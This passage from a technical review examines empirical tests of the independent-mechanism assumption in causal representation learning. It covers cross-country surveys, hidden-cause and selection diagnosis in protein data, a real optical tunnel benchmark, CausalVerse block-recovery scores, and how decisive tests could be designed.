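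The survey is not a conclusive refutation either. The model assumes that the latent variables affect people's answers in the same way in every country. If a question about religion means something different in another language, the model can only fit the different answers by changing a latent mechanism. The three coarse variables may also combine causes that vary separately, as total cholesterol does.

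Garg and colleagues tested the priors on simulated data, where they knew which mechanisms had changed. There were 12 domains and three latent variables, and one mechanism changed in each of nine domains:

| Version of the model | Error in identifying changes | Error in how latent variables affect the data | Fit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both priors | 0.260 | 8.45 | −13.3 |
| No minimum size of change | 0.547 | 10.51 | −12.0 |
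| Every mechanism free to change everywhere | Not applicable | 10.89 | −10.5 |

The versions that fitted the data better recovered the truth less well, because they could explain the data with changes that had not happened. A good fit therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms changed. The figure of 0.260 is also close to what a model would have scored by reporting no changes, which is 0.25, since only nine of the 36 possible changes were real. The comparison shows that weaker priors lead the model to report false changes, but not that the full model reliably finds the real ones.

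Garg and colleagues also analysed surveys of American political opinion, dividing respondents by region and by whether they lived in a rural, suburban or urban area. These groups differed mainly along a single left–right dimension, which left the model little variation to learn from. The researchers then had a language model write survey answers while altering one opinion or party allegiance at a time. Their method recovered most of the topics, although the variables for regulation and immigration also contained information about party. The changes were sparse by design, so this result is evidence about the method and not about political opinion.

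### When separate mechanisms seem to shift together

Hidden variables can also make mechanisms appear to change together when they do not. Suppose a clinic records each patient's age, cough and headache, but not air pollution, which worsens both symptoms. In a more polluted city, P(cough | age) and P(headache | age) both differ, although only the mechanism for pollution has changed. A test that used only the clinic's records would wrongly reject independent change.

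Selection, meaning a rule that determines which cases enter the dataset, has a similar effect. Suppose that half the people in each of two towns are old, and that 40% of the old and 20% of the young have a severe illness. The first town's records cover everybody. The second town's records cover everybody who is severely ill, but only a quarter of the others:

| Quantity in the records | First town | Second town |
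|---|---|---|
| Share who are old | 50% | 58% |
| Severely ill, among the old | 40% | 73% |
| Severely ill, among the young | 20% | 50% |

The distribution of age and the mechanism for illness both seem to have changed, but the people in the two towns are alike and only the rule for keeping records differs.

Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, found a way to tell the two cases apart. A change in a hidden common cause alters the apparent mechanisms of its direct effects. A change in a selection rule generally alters the apparent mechanisms of everything upstream of the rule, including age in the example. They therefore take the variables whose mechanisms shift together and compute

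coverage = (number of these variables) / (number of these variables and all their ancestors)

where ancestors are direct and indirect causes. Under selection, coverage should be 1. In the pollution example it is only 2/3, because age affects the symptoms but does not shift with them.

Their algorithm tests every mechanism for differences between pairs of domains, looks for variables whose changes coincide, and diagnoses selection if coverage is at least 0.6. At this threshold, it would misclassify the pollution example, so the method is better suited to larger graphs, where a hidden cause usually leaves more of the ancestors unaffected.

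Nanavati and colleagues tried the algorithm on the protein measurements that Perry and colleagues had used. They first created a hidden common cause by deleting the protein PKC from the data. The algorithm correctly identified a hidden cause and found three of the four proteins that PKC directly affects, along with two proteins further downstream. In a second test, they kept only the cells with the highest PKC levels and then deleted PKC. The algorithm correctly identified selection and found six of PKC's eight ancestors. These are good results for real data, although the algorithm was given the accepted network instead of learning it.

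In the original data, with nothing deleted, the mechanisms of three pairs of proteins shifted together. Nanavati and colleagues attribute this to known interactions and shared regulation. This is one of the few direct observations of whether measured mechanisms change independently, and these did not. But the method assumes that all underlying changes are sparse and independent, so it always attributes a joint shift to a hidden cause or to selection. A drug that acted directly on two proteins would produce the same pattern. The method therefore cannot test whether changes are independent, though it can help find hidden variables if they are.

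### Three methods on a real optical system

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested methods, not assumptions. The experiment used a closed tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters in the middle and a camera at the other end. The latent variables were the five settings the experimenters controlled: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. Sensors recorded the light's intensity, the electric current and the filter angles.

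The mixing function is simple by the standards of the field. The pixel values are roughly proportional to the brightness settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the difference between their angles. Reflections from the filter frames also reveal each angle separately, so different settings produce different pictures. A neural network trained on images labeled with the true settings could recover all five settings from new images. The main complication is that the flickering light and the camera add noise, and the strength of this noise depends on the filter angles.

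Gamella and colleagues also replaced the tunnel with a noise-free simulator that produced similar images from the same settings. If a method works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, the real mixing process is probably responsible. If it fails on both, the problem probably lies at least partly in the training or implementation.

The first method, contrastive CRL, learns from domains that each differ by an intervention on one latent variable. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images, with causal relations and interventions that matched its assumptions. Its MCC was 0.891 on the simulated images but only 0.285 on the real ones. The five variables form ten pairs, and the method got an average of 7.6 arrows wrong in the real data, compared with two in the simulation. The method assumes a mixing function without noise. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes the interventions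 hard to detect, which would explain the difference.

The second method compares different views of the same settings, such as an image and a sensor reading, and tries to recover the latent variables they share. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, even though those sensors could not always distinguish different settings. But it failed to recover either angle from the images and the corresponding angle sensor. The angles should have been easier, because the sensor reading is almost exactly the angle. The encoder for the sensor worked, but the encoder for the images did not recover the angle. Performance was about the same on simulated data, so noise does not explain the failure.

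The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labelled with which variable the experimenters changed at each step. Each group of learned variables should predict its own setting and no other. The average R² for the correct settings was only 0.092 on real data and 0.120 in the simulation, while the highest R² for a wrong setting averaged 0.620 and 0.636. Gamella and colleagues could not establish why. They had left out a step that the original work used to choose between trained models, because it requires the true latent variables, which a real user would not have.

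None of these failures is evidence against modularity. The experimenters drew the settings from their own causal models, which they had programmed so that one mechanism could change without the others. Data from the real tunnel show whether the methods can handle a physical mixing process. Contrastive CRL could not, and the other two had trouble even without the noise. Gamella and colleagues point out that success would have been less informative than failure, since a method that works on this tunnel might still fail on a more complicated system.

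### Blocks are easier to recover than single variables

*CausalVerse* tests methods on more realistic scenes than most simulations, while still giving researchers access to the true latent variables. One experiment used images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring and light bending as it passes between materials. The scores below are averages over the three scenes:

| Method | MCC | R² for the block |
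|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true latent variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Multiview learning | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |

Three of the four methods without access to the true variables recovered the blocks well, but none recovered the individual variables well. This is roughly what the theory predicts. The data had only four views, too few for Kong and colleagues' component-wise theorem, and the mechanism sparsity method requires a sparse causal graph, but the graph had not been made sparse. The multiview and contrastive methods are designed to recover only blocks, so their low MCC does not mean they failed. According to *CausalVerse*, the conditions for block-wise recovery held. But R² can miss leakage, so these scores may overstate how cleanly the methods separated the blocks.

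Other experiments varied the conditions directly. When *CausalVerse* supplied enough views of the spring scene, the MCC of Kong and colleagues' method clearly improved, which supports the claim that insufficient change was part of the problem. Wrong domain labels did much more damage. They lowered the method's R² to −6.77 in a separate set of images of people in rooms, which means its squared errors were almost eight times those from always guessing the average. This is worrying for real applications, because a label such as a hospital's name may not correspond to the differences that matter. For example, two scanners in one hospital may differ more than scanners of the same model in two hospitals.

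### What would decisive tests require?

To test modularity, researchers need an action whose target they know from how the action works. If they infer the target from the results, their test has the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues described. They also need to measure the variables directly or learn them by a method that does not assume modularity. They can then check whether every variable other than the target responds to its direct causes as before. Finding no difference is not enough, because the sample may be too small to reveal one, so they should report how large a change the data can rule out.

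Gene experiments could meet many of these conditions if other evidence established each gene's direct causes. An apparatus like the light tunnel could meet them more easily if experimenters studied variables that its physical parts connect, such as the brightness of the light, the current and the sensor readings, instead of settings that a computer program connects. They could then replace one part, such as a sensor, and test whether the relationships among the other variables stayed the same.

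These experiments would not be good tests of the minimal-change principle, because the experimenters decide how many things to alter. To test it, researchers need domains that nobody designed, such as hospitals or countries, and should not choose pairs of domains because a classifier did badly on them. They have to specify the variables, the causal graph and the smallest change that counts before looking at the results. They should also try priors that do not favour sparsity, and check whether the number of detected changes stays low as the sample size grows.

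Even then, a high count could be due to a hidden cause or a selection rule. Researchers would have to record how each case entered the data and measure the most plausible missing causes. If adding those causes lowers the count, they should check the larger model on new domains, for the same reason as in the climate example.
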